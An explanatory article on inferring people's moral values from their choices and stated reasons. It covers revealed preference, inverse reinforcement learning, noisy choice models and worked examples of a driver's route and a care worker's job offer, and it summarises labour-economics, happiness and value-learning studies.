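# Inferring people's moral values from their behaviour and their words, and why actions and held values differ

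## Values, choices and reward functions: the basic ideas

Value inference means trying to work out which values matter to a person, and how much, from what they do and what they say or write to justify it. Economists have inferred preferences from purchases since the 1930s. Computer scientists took up a similar problem around 2000, at first so that machines could learn tasks from human demonstrations. Some now apply the same tools to moral values, mostly because they want software that acts for people to respect what those people care about. All of this work faces the difficulty that people's actions often don't match the values they would defend, and an observer who sees only the actions may not notice the mismatch.

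### Values and value systems

A value is an abstract standard, such as fairness or sustainability, that a person treats as a reason for judging and acting. Value preferences are the relative importance a person gives to different values. They can be a ranking (freedom above safety) or a set of weights (freedom counts twice as much as safety). A value system is a set of values and one person's value preferences over them.

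*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a highway that takes slightly longer but burns much less fuel. The choice involves two values, efficiency and sustainability. To be used in calculations, each value needs a grounding, which is a measurable meaning in one domain. Here, efficiency is measured by travel time and sustainability by fuel use. Using more time or fuel is worse, so the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

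| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total if efficiency counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability but still takes the slower road, because it saves a lot of fuel and adds little delay. Someone who saw only the car on the highway would probably conclude that the driver values sustainability more than efficiency.

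That mismatch is why held values need to be distinguished from displayed values. A held value is one the person endorses on reflection, whether or not a given action serves it. A displayed value is one an observer would attribute to the person from the action alone. The driver holds both efficiency and sustainability as values and puts efficiency first, but the trip displays sustainability. A value-action gap is a difference between the values a person holds or states and the values their conduct displays. Neither side of the gap is automatically the true one. A driver who speaks warmly of sustainability but crosses the city centre every morning may be fooling himself, or he may be late for work or never have heard of the highway.

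One trip also establishes little about the driver's weights. The highway is the better choice for anyone who weights efficiency less than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability, so seeing a driver choose it gives the observer only an upper limit on that ratio. The ratio depends on the units, so the same driver would need a different weight if time were measured in minutes instead of hours. This is why Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights need careful interpretation.

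Psychologists have drawn up general lists of values intended for all contexts. Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values has ten, including security, self-direction and benevolence. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, has a shorter list that includes care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023) object that such lists are too generic for practical decisions, and that experts wrote them without involving the people concerned. They prefer context-specific values, which researchers identify and define for one decision context, usually after reading what citizens have written about it. For example, landscape matters a great deal in a dispute over wind turbines, but neither general list includes it.

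Context can also change the order of the values. Liscio and colleagues mention a person who generally values freedom over safety but puts safety first during a pandemic. This person need not be inconsistent. Closing the cafés in an ordinary winter would take a good deal of freedom from everyone and protect few people. In a pandemic the same closure protects many more, and "safety" partly comes to mean not infecting strangers rather than protecting oneself. Liscio and colleagues treat the reversal as a change of priorities, but the weights could also have stayed the same while the stakes changed, as when a large enough fuel saving outweighed a value with double the weight. Behaviour alone will rarely show which happened. Either way, a researcher who applied the general ranking to pandemic policy would predict the wrong choices.

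### Revealed preference

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from economics. Economists of the early twentieth century explained purchases by utility, roughly the satisfaction that goods give, but nobody could measure it reliably. In 1938 Paul Samuelson began a programme that started from prices and purchases instead. According to *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006), he was trying to do without the concept of utility.

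Suppose a shopper has 10 euros, bread costs 2 euros a loaf and apples cost 1 euro each. She buys three loaves and four apples, although she could have bought two loaves and five apples for 9 euros. Her purchase reveals a preference for the first basket over the second. A revealed preference is a preference that an observer attributes to someone because they chose one available option over another. An observer can also test whether her choices are consistent. If she later buys the second basket at prices at which she could still have afforded the first, no single stable preference explains both choices.

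Revealed preference theory was meant to do without utility, but in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proved that it is logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory, in which the numbers assigned to options show only how they rank. This result helps anyone who wants to infer preferences, because it means that sufficiently consistent choices can always be described as maximizing some quantity.

In the shop, prices and the budget fix the choice set, meaning the options that were really open to the person. Outside a shop, the observer usually has to assume the choice set and can get it wrong, as with the driver who does not know about the highway. The shopper's choice also shows only a preference between baskets, not why she wanted the third loaf. She may like bread, or she may be feeding a neighbour. Philosophers have objected to treating choices as evidence of values at all, and the case of a worker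 who accepts a job while disliking its pay shows how strong that objection is.

### Choices in sequence

Much of what people do is a series of small choices, each of which changes what they can do next. Computer scientists describe such behaviour with terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is the situation a person is in, and an action is something the person can do there. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A reward function gives a number to each state and action, and researchers model the person as trying to maximise the total over time.

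In Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' driving example, each stretch of road is a state, and choosing the next stretch at an intersection is an action. A stretch's average travel time determines its reward for efficiency, and its average fuel consumption determines its reward for sustainability. Adding up each reward along the trajectory gives the trip one score for efficiency and one for sustainability, which the driver's weights combine into a single score.

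A reward function is a single column of numbers that combines everything that moves a person. For a driver, this could include moral values, comfort, habit and fear of tunnels. The function describes the person's values only when a researcher splits it into parts and ties each part to a value through a grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do this by assumption. In their model, the driver's total reward is a weighted sum of the value scores, and anything other than values matters only to break ties.

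### The inverse problem and its many solutions

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function and looks for good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with optimal behaviour and looks for the reward function that the person or machine is optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount that Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function from which an artificial agent could learn to do a task well.

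Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a person in one situation can take action a, b or c, and always picks a. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 explain this perfectly, but so do 3, 1 and 2, which reverse the order of b and c, and 3, 0 and 0, which rank b and c equally. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a case like this to show that optimal behaviour carries no information about how a person ranks the options they never take. This is a serious limitation for inferring values. If a is "keep the promise", b is "break it and apologise" and c is "break it and lie", how a person ranks b against c is a good part of their moral outlook, but we can't learn it from the behaviour of someone who always keeps their promises.

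A reward of zero for everything also fits the behaviour. Every action is then equally good, so always picking action *a* is optimal, as is any other habit. Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, calls solutions like this silly, but the behaviour does not rule them out.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and added rules for choosing among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. They preferred functions that make the observed behaviour score as far as possible above the alternatives, and they also favoured small rewards, with zero for most situations. With the three actions, the first rule would assign a high number to a and the same low number to b and c. That is a definite answer, but it implies that the person is indifferent between b and c, and there is no evidence of that.

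Sequences of choices add another source of ambiguity. Suppose a driver's reward function is changed to add a bonus for reaching a certain bridge and subtract it when the driver leaves the bridge. The total reward for every complete trip stays the same, and so does the best route. Rawat and Rust describe the general version, in which the adjustment to each action depends on where that action is expected to lead. The adjusted and true rewards produce identical behaviour in the original environment. If the roads change so that the same actions lead somewhere else, the adjustments no longer cancel out and the two reward functions can predict different behaviour.

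How much this matters depends on the purpose. Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps in which researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Any reward function that reproduces good driving is enough to recommend a good route. A researcher who wants to know whether a driver cares more about safety or scenery has to be more careful about which function to use, because two functions that recommend the same roads may weight them quite differently.

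An observer also may not know what the person believed would happen. A driver who avoids the highway may dislike highways or may wrongly think this one is jammed. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* reports an experiment in which people used others' known tastes to infer the outcomes of their choices. Its 43 participants first learned which foods two other players liked, then watched them choose between slot machines that dispensed food, without seeing what came out. From the players' tastes and choices, the participants worked out what each machine dispensed, and a model of this inference fitted the participants' own later choices better than models of simple copying did. Researchers who want to infer tastes from choices need to know what outcomes the person expected, and they commonly assume that the person's beliefs are correct.

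### Noisy choices

Real people do not always pick a. The usual way to allow for this is the noisy-rational choice model, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its worth:

P(option) = exp(β × worth of the option) ÷ sum of exp(β × worth) over all options

The number β (beta) sets how closely the choices follow worth. Suppose a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 1.

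| β | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 3 | 95% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows the choices approach those of the perfect optimiser, who always takes a.

Noise in the choices helps the observer. Someone with β = 1 takes b about 2.7 times as often as c, and from that ratio the observer can calculate that b is worth more, and by how much relative to the noise. Earlier, the observer couldn't compare b with c because the person chose with perfect consistency. An all-zero reward no longer fits either, since it predicts that the person will take each option a third of the time.

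A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. In this model, the absolute level of worth is not identifiable, because adding 10 to the worth of all three options leaves every probability unchanged. Only differences in worth matter, as Rawat and Rust show. The scale of those differences is not identifiable either, because doubling all the worths and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, also notes this trade-off. Choices in this model therefore can't distinguish a person who cares mildly and chooses carefully from one who cares intensely and chooses carelessly. Researchers often fix β by assumption, and the strength of the inferred preferences then depends on that assumption.

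In a sequence of choices, the worth of each choice includes what it leads to. Turning into a slow, unpleasant side street can be worth a lot to a driver if the street leads to the highway. A reward function can easily be made to reproduce such driving exactly by setting the reward for each turn to the logarithm of its observed frequency. Rawat and Rust explain that this shortcut fails because it counts the value of reaching the highway as part of the side street's own reward.

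Researchers explain the noise in the formula in different ways. Economists who use the formula usually assume that people always choose the best option, but that the observer cannot see everything that makes it best (the driver had to pick up a child that day). IRL researchers more often derive the formula by assuming that the person gets a bonus for varied behaviour, as in the widely used maximum entropy method. Others treat the noise as error. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that the economists' version and the bonus version, suitably scaled, predict the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions could show which is right. Kang's examples include a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers. If 9 workers in 100 take the offer that looks worst, the formula fits equally well whether they blundered or had good reasons that the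 economist could not see, but the two explanations support different conclusions about their values.

### From evidence to a value system

Even a well-identified reward function is not yet a value system. Liscio and colleagues divide value inference into three steps.

1. **Identification:** find the values that are relevant to the decision context.
2. **Estimation:** work out how each person ranks or weights those values.
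3. **Aggregation:** combine the individual value systems into one for the group.

Errors in one step carry over into the next. Suppose our driver avoids the city centre because there is a school on the way. If the researcher's list of values contains only efficiency and sustainability, the estimation step will attribute the detour to sustainability, and more data of the same kind will make this mistake look more certain. Aggregation also involves a moral decision. One method picks the value system closest to the majority, while another keeps the distance to the most dissatisfied person as small as possible. If people fall into distinct groups, a single consensus may not represent any of them.

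Liscio and colleagues want to infer people's values from both their actions and the justifications they give for them. These justifications, called motivations, are the reasons a person writes or speaks in support of a choice, such as the sentence a citizen adds after voting for a wind farm. The researchers criticise questionnaires about values because direct questions often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not reflect real-life behaviour, and because survey questions about values are not tied to any context. A motivation is also verbal, but it explains a concrete choice that the person has just made.

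When people's answers differ from their real-life behaviour, there is a value-action gap. This doesn't mean the answers are wrong about what they value, unless we have already decided to judge values by behaviour.

Liscio and colleagues also do not trust actions alone, and write that value preferences are often only implicit in what people do. They repeat two criticisms of IRL. The first, that it assumes people are aware of their own reward functions, seems too strong, since the method needs only behaviour that fits some reward function, whether or not the person could describe it. The second, that it cannot estimate a person's rationality and value preferences at the same time, is harder to answer, and is a more general form of the trade-off between β and worth discussed above.

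Their own remedy is to ask the person. They imagine Amber, who takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules and whose estimated value system differs greatly from the group's. The list of values may lack something she cares about, the software may have misinterpreted her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the others. So a software assistant asks her why she voted for a particular proposal, shows her the values it found in her arguments, and lets her correct the result.

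## Taking a job despite disliking its pay

People often accept jobs whose pay they dislike. Pay may matter little to such a worker, but we can't tell from her acceptance alone, because it doesn't show which other jobs she could have had, what she believed about them or why she said yes.

### One acceptance, worked by hand

In an invented example, a worker chooses job X, in a care home, over job Y, at an insurance company. An observer scores job X 2 for pay and 8 for service to others, and job Y 6 for pay and 5 for service. Pay here stands for whatever values an income serves, such as security or independence.

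The observer does not know how the worker weights pay against service, and at first considers three weightings equally likely. With weights of 0.3 for pay and 0.7 for service, job X is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2 to her, and job Y is worth 5.3. Given this difference, she has a 71.1 percent chance of picking X under the noisy-rational choice model with β set to 1. The other rows are calculated the same way.

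| Weights (pay, service) | Worth of X | Worth of Y | Chance of choosing X | Probability of these weights after she chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.7 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 0.711 | 0.58 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.378 | 0.31 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 0.130 | 0.11 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence. The observer multiplies each starting probability by the chance that a person with those weights would choose X, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the starting probabilities are equal, the first row is 0.711 ÷ (0.711 + 0.378 + 0.130) = 0.58. The observer's average estimate of the weight on pay drops from 0.50 to 0.40. The chance that pay matters more to her than service is still about one in nine.

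### If job Y was never open to her

Suppose instead that the insurance company had no vacancy, and her only alternative was unemployment, which scores 0 for both pay and service. Then almost anyone would take job X. The probability of taking it is 0.998, 0.993 and 0.978 under the three sets of weights, so after the update each set still has a probability of about one third, and the observer has learned almost nothing about her values.

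An observer who wrongly assumes that Y was on offer will get the first table instead, and will infer that she puts service first when she may not. The error grows if she renews her contract a year later and the observer makes the same assumption again, because the probability of the service-heavy weights then rises from 58 to 76 percent.

A more careful observer would allow for uncertainty about whether Y was open to her. If there is an even chance that it was, the three probabilities are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26, which support a much weaker conclusion. Her acceptance of X also lowers the probability that Y was available from 50 to 29 percent, because people with no other offer nearly always accept.

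### Six reasons for saying yes

Even when the observer knows which options the person had, the calculation treats accepting the job as a trade-off between pay and service. Other explanations exist, and each needs a different kind of further evidence.

| Why she took job X | What would help to show it |
|---|---|
| She gives up pay for the sake of service | She turns down a real offer of better-paid work, but would accept if it were just as useful to others |
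| She had no alternative | Her other applications failed, and she leaves as soon as a better-paid offer arrives |
| She wrongly expects the pay to rise | She names a future salary that the employer's pay scale rules out, and reconsiders when she sees the scale |
| Habit | She has always worked in care homes and looked at no other vacancies, but hesitates when someone puts two offers side by side |
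| Duty to her family | She looks for other work when her family's needs change |
| She thinks the pay is unjust but takes the job anyway | She says so, joins a union or votes for a strike |

Some of this evidence is ambiguous too. A worker who leaves for a better-paid job may have had no alternative before, or may have just found out that her pay will never rise. Knowing when she saw the pay scale would help to tell which. Family duty can also lead a worker either to leave or to stay. A worker with three children may feel obliged to take the insurance job, while one whose father lives next door to the care home may feel obliged to stay near him. In the second case, the observer would mistake loyalty to one person for a general concern with service.

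A worker's choice between X, Y and unemployment cannot show whether she thinks the pay is unjust. A worker who finds the pay fair and one who feels exploited can rank the three options the same way, and will then act the same way. The second worker thinks the employer should offer more, but a better-paid version of job X isn't one of her options. Her silence would not show that she approves, since she might lose the job for complaining.

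### What workers would give up for better conditions

Real labour-market data can mislead in the same way. If workers dislike irregular hours, we would expect jobs with irregular hours to pay more to compensate. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, found the reverse in American survey data, even after adjusting for education, age and other characteristics. People whose schedules changed from week to week earned about 8 percent less than others, and people with a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10 percent more. Workers with better prospects probably get both better pay and better hours, while many of the rest never had such jobs to choose from. This is more plausible than workers accepting lower wages to get worse hours.

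Mas and Pallais set the job options themselves. They advertised for telephone interviewers in 68 American metropolitan areas. On the application form, each applicant read two job descriptions and said which job they would choose if both were available. About 7,000 applicants answered. In the main comparisons, one job was a standard 40-hour office week, from 9 to 5, and the other had different conditions. The hourly wages differed by a random amount of up to $5, which let the researchers estimate how large a wage cut people would accept for the conditions they preferred.

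On average, applicants would give up 20 percent of their wages to avoid a job where the employer sets their hours a week ahead, including evenings and weekends. Almost 40 percent would refuse such a job even if it paid 25 percent more than the standard one. Applicants would give up an average of 8 percent for the option of working from home. The average is a poor guide to how much individuals value setting their own schedule, because most would give up nothing for it, while the quarter who value it most would give up at least 10 percent of their wages.

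Many applicants did not read the job descriptions carefully. When two jobs were identical except that one description ended by saying the job was unavailable, 13 percent picked the unavailable one. Someone who answers at random will pick the right job half the time, so the share of inattentive applicants was probably about a quarter. Mas and Pallais corrected for this. If 80 percent of applicants picked a job, for instance, the correction would put the share among attentive applicants at about 92 percent. Without it, an observer would mistake some careless choices for a preference for low wages.

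The choices were not binding, and applicants might have tried to please the employer. Mas and Pallais promised not to look at the answers before hiring, and they got similar results from a nationally representative survey with no job at stake. Their estimates are good evidence of what certain working conditions are worth to people but weaker evidence about values, because someone who would give up a fifth of her wages to avoid evening work may want to put her children to bed, protect her sleep or sing in a choir.

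The typical applicant slightly preferred the fixed week to a job that let people choose how many hours to work, up to 40. This preference was hard to understand from the choices alone. Mas and Pallais asked a separate group of online workers to explain their choices, and those who preferred the fixed hours often said they would find it hard to make themselves work as much as they wanted to.

### Choosing the job that will make you less happy

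In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) compared the options people chose with the options those people expected to make them happier. Their surveys had 2,699 respondents, and one question offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep on work nights. The second paid $140,000 a year but had unusual hours and allowed around 6 hours of sleep.

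Across all the scenarios, choice and expected happiness agreed 83 percent of the time. On the sleep question, the disagreements went almost entirely in one direction. In a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 12 percent of respondents would take the money although they expected the extra sleep to make them happier. The figure was 7 percent in a nationally representative sample and 23 percent among students at Cornell University. In each group, only about 1 percent chose sleep while expecting to be happier with the money. Careless answers would probably have produced a more even split.

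Another scenario from Benjamin and colleagues offered students a fascinating summer internship that would not advance their careers, or a probably boring one that would help them get a job. Among students who expected a difference in happiness, 35 percent chose the boring internship although they thought the fascinating one would make them happier, and 3 percent chose the fascinating one although they thought the boring one would. Across the scenarios, students' own expected happiness was by far the best predictor of their choices, but their ratings of the options on sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped predict them.

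Only 7 percent of the students said that any reversals they had made were mistakes, though an economist could treat these reversals that way. Some respondents also said which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28 percent of cases this differed from the option they thought they would choose. This question addresses held values more directly than the others, and the answers suggest that an observer would be wrong to take a good share of these choices as endorsements.

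All of these choices were hypothetical. The same four economists, Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones, later studied a real one in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014). They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the residencies (hospital training programmes) they wanted to join. A national matching system uses these rankings to place students, and its design gives them almost no reason to rank dishonestly. The students had thought about the decision for months. The researchers also knew which options the students were choosing between. They point out that an observer usually sees only the chosen option and can't be certain what else was available.

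Each student rated their top four programmes for expected happiness and for nine features, such as prestige and social life. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature predicted the student's ranking and how strongly it predicted which programme the student expected to be happiest in.

| Feature of the programme | Weight in the ranking | Weight in expected happiness during training |
|---|---|---|
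| Prestige and status | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Desirability for the student's partner | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Future career prospects | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Social life | 1.6 | 3.3 |

If two programmes differed only by 20 points of prestige on a 100-point scale, a student would rank the more prestigious one higher 62 percent of the time, but would expect to be happier there 50 percent of the time, no more often than chance. Prestige might bring happiness later, so students also predicted their happiness in the first ten years of their career, in the rest of it and after retirement. A measure that combined all these periods still gave prestige little weight.

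An observer who saw only the rankings would say that these students value prestige, and that is a fair description of the values they display. It is less clear whether they hold prestige as a value. A student may think prestige is shallow but pursue it for her parents' sake, or may see it as a sign of good training. When asked directly, 17 percent said that the list they had submitted was not their "true preference order". Most of the written explanations mentioned family or location, and Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these lists may express a household's preferences more than one person's.

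Neither study included questions about moral values. People can fully endorse a choice that they expect to make them less happy, so a gap between choice and expected happiness does not by itself show a value-action gap.

### Commitment, preference and true interests

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought such choices were common and that economic theory did not account for them well. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment. You act from sympathy when you help a stranger because his suffering upsets you, so helping him makes you feel better too. Commitment means choosing an option that you expect to leave you worse off than an available alternative, for instance because you think it is right. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) highlights Sen's point that people's choices may be a compromise between their own welfare and other things that matter to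 them.

Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy protests, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. This argument works only if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, and so lost nothing. If he would have taken it because he thought that was the decent thing to do, he would have made a sacrifice, and he can reasonably object when someone else imposes it on him. An employer who says that the pay must suit the care worker because she accepted it makes the same argument as the second boy.

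Economists can avoid Sen's objection by defining what a person prefers as whatever she chooses. But then "she prefers job X" only means that she chose it, so it does not help explain the choice.

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman offers a better way to keep the word "preference". He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking that takes in everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including duties. Under this definition, commitment helps shape a preference, so a worker who takes job X out of duty prefers it, however much she dislikes the pay. Hausman also argues that choices alone don't reveal preferences, because choices also depend on beliefs and constraints.

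This fits the care worker well, but a researcher can't infer her value preferences from a total ranking alone, because it puts X above Y without showing how much service, pay or family loyalty contributed.

In *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008), John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian ask when choices are likely to mislead. They contrast revealed preferences with "normative preferences", which represent a person's true interests. They expect the two to diverge most when people choose passively, when the decision is complex, when people have little experience of it, when third parties market the options, and when benefits and drawbacks arrive at different times. Most of these conditions can apply to a job. Few people have tried both of the jobs they are choosing between, pay rises come later if at all, and staying on for another year requires no decision. The list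 is useful for deciding which choices to distrust. But it assumes that people have true interests separate from both their choices and their words, and an observer would need another way to find out what those interests are.

### Talk is cheap

Defenders of revealed preference reasonably reply that people must give something up when they choose, but not when they state a preference. Anyone can tell an interviewer that they would accept lower pay to help others. But a worker who turns down a real offer of job Y gives up four points of pay for three points of service. If she chooses without error, she must weight service at least a third more than pay, and no statement could have given the observer such a firm bound. People also flatter themselves in surveys. Mas and Pallais mention a large literature on whether hypothetical answers match what people do in real markets.

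The reply holds only if job Y was available. If her only alternative was unemployment, she gave up very little by taking job X, about as little as people usually give up by talking. But a care worker who tells her manager that the pay is unjust may be risking more than she did by taking the job.

What people say when nothing is at stake is not always inaccurate, as the similar results from Mas and Pallais's applicants and survey respondents show (although neither group's choices were binding). Benjamin and colleagues add that self-reports may be more informative than real choices when temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family distorts the choices. When someone knows her options and has to give something up to choose one, her choice seems the best evidence of how much pay she would trade for something else. It is poor evidence of her reasons and no evidence of whether she thinks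 the terms are fair.

### From preferences to reasons

Part of the dispute is about the word "preference". In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise AI researchers for treating preferences as an adequate stand-in for human values. They note that a preference can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgement that it is better overall. The care worker may be disposed to choose job X, like job Y more, and be unable to say which is better overall. *Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) raises the related problem that preferences have several layers and it is unclear which should count as authoritative.

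Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by each value separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. The weighing may not produce an answer, although a weighted sum of pay and service assumes that it always does. In their example, a person must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither option better without finding them equally good.

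Philosophers have a test for whether someone is torn between two options or indifferent. Suppose the care worker can't say whether X or Y is better, and still can't after the insurance company adds a small amount to its offer. Then she didn't see the jobs as equally good, because any raise would have broken a tie. If she picked each job about half the time, both before and after the raise, the noisy-rational model would treat the jobs as nearly equal in worth. Her choices would hardly show whether she was torn or indifferent, so an observer would have to ask her.

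Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people's decisions alone show enough about what they mean by values such as helpfulness. They suggest combining models of human decisions with what language models have learned from text about how people use such words.

Knowing someone's reasons also helps predict what she will do in situations where she hasn't been observed. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes inferring values from other values as well as from behaviour. In the paper's main example, Miriam gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. An observer using IRL might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. A utility function can represent that she values both being vaccinated and avoiding the flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

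Under the proposed formula, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the other things the person cares about. To use invented numbers, suppose Miriam scores having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30 to 10 percent. Her expected loss falls from 30 to 10, so being vaccinated is worth 20 to her. If she were already immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her.

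The same reasoning can separate two explanations of the care worker's choice. Suppose the observer knows that she looks after her father, who lives next door to the care home. If he moves away, she will probably look for other work if she took job X to be near him, but stay if she took it for the sake of service. With this one extra fact about what she cares about, the observer can make a testable prediction that the weights for pay and service could not provide.

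The method relies on knowing what she believes, and several chains of reasons can lead her to accept the job. It works best for things people value as a means to something else. If she cares about both her father and the residents for their own sake, the formula won't show which matters more to her.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. The care worker may want job X because she mistakenly believes her pay will double in two years. Asking what she expects to earn would expose the mistake, but anyone trying to help her would still have to decide whether to go by what she wants now or by what she would want if she had seen the pay scale.

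## Simulated drivers and firefighters: recovering value weights that are known in advance

Nobody knows exactly how much weight a real care worker gives to pay, so nobody can check an observer's estimate of it. In a simulation, researchers can choose the weights, program a person to act on them, and see whether a method recovers them from the behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did this with firefighters and drivers. Their method recovered the firefighters' weights almost perfectly but got some of the drivers' weights badly wrong, even though it reproduced the drivers' routes.

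The method needs a list of values in advance and has two stages. First, experts compare trajectories on one value at a time, and a program learns a grounding for each value from their answers. The program then uses an individual's behaviour to learn how much weight that individual gives each value.

### Learning what a value means

The first stage could also use behaviour, such as the routes of a driver who cares only about sustainability. But optimal behaviour shows nothing about the ranking of options that nobody takes, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, the program receives a number y between 0 and 1 that expresses how much better the first one serves the value:

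y = exp(score of first) ÷ [exp(score of first) + exp(score of second)]

This is the noisy-rational choice formula for two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. It usually gives the probability that someone will prefer the first option, but here y measures how well the first trajectory serves a value compared with the second. A y of 0.5 means that they serve it equally well, and a y near 1 means that the first serves it much better. In the two-route example, the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency and the highway −2.1, so y is 0.57. For sustainability the scores are −2.0 and −1.2, so y is 0.31.

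A neural network, which is a flexible function with many adjustable parameters, then assigns a reward to each state and action and adds up the rewards along each trajectory. Putting these totals into the same formula gives the network's own estimate, p. Training adjusts the parameters to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −average of [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

If the network starts by rating the two routes as equally efficient, p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss is lowest, at 0.682, when p is 0.57. This happens when the network's scores for the two routes differ by 0.3, as the true scores do. Any two scores with that difference, such as 8.2 and 7.9, give the same loss. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learned scores equal the true ones plus a constant. The constant never changes which trajectory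 has the higher weighted total.

The size of the differences does matter, which is why the experts have to say how much better a trajectory is. Suppose they said only that the highway is more sustainable. A network that put the gap at 0.1 instead of 0.8 would agree with them. For a driver who counts efficiency double, the highway would then lose 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 on efficiency and gain only 0.1 on sustainability, so the program would expect her to take the city centre. With the true scores, she takes the highway, which wins by −5.4 to −5.6. (One sentence in the paper swaps the routes at this point, but the numbers are clear.)

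No human expert could report that y is 0.57. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking people to rate each trajectory on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula. This seems workable, but the weights would then compare rating points instead of minutes and litres, so they would depend on how generously the experts used the scale for each value.

In the experiments, a computer calculated every comparison from the true scores, using 10,000 pairs of trajectories for each of the firefighters' values and 7,000 for each of the drivers'. On 1,000 new random pairs, the learned groundings agreed with the true ones at least 98.7 percent of the time for firefighters and every time for drivers, whatever weights the researchers used to combine the values. People could hardly make so many comparisons, and the researchers list the need for human experts as a drawback of this stage.

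### Learning one person's weights

The second stage uses maximum entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. Many patterns of behaviour could produce the averages an observer records, such as a driver's average travel time and fuel use. The method picks the pattern with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this choice lets the observer assume as little as possible beyond the recorded behaviour. When each action has only one possible outcome, the result is the noisy-rational choice model applied to whole trajectories.

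The program finds the weights by trial and correction:

1. Start with a guess at the weights.
2. Compute the policy that follows from them. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.
3. Compute how often someone with this policy would visit each state and take each action there.
4. Compare these visit counts with those of the observed person.
5. Raise the weight of any value that the person achieves more of than the policy does, and lower the weight of any value that the person achieves less of.
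6. Repeat from step 2 until the counts match.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) sets out the result behind the correction in step 5. The weights move in the direction of the difference between the observed averages and the averages that the current policy would produce. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted their version from *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which trains a whole neural network in this way. They instead keep the groundings from the first stage fixed and adjust only the weights.

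This can be worked out by hand with the two routes. Suppose a driver with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability chooses noisily, with β at 1. The highway is worth 0.2 more to her than the city centre, so she takes it on 55 percent of her trips. The observer first guesses weights of 1 and 1, which make the highway worth 0.5 more and predict that she will take it 62 percent of the time. She takes the city centre, the faster route, more often than predicted, so the observer raises the weight on efficiency and lowers the one on sustainability. With small enough steps, the corrections end at weights of about 1.12 and 0.67, which match the observed 55 percent.

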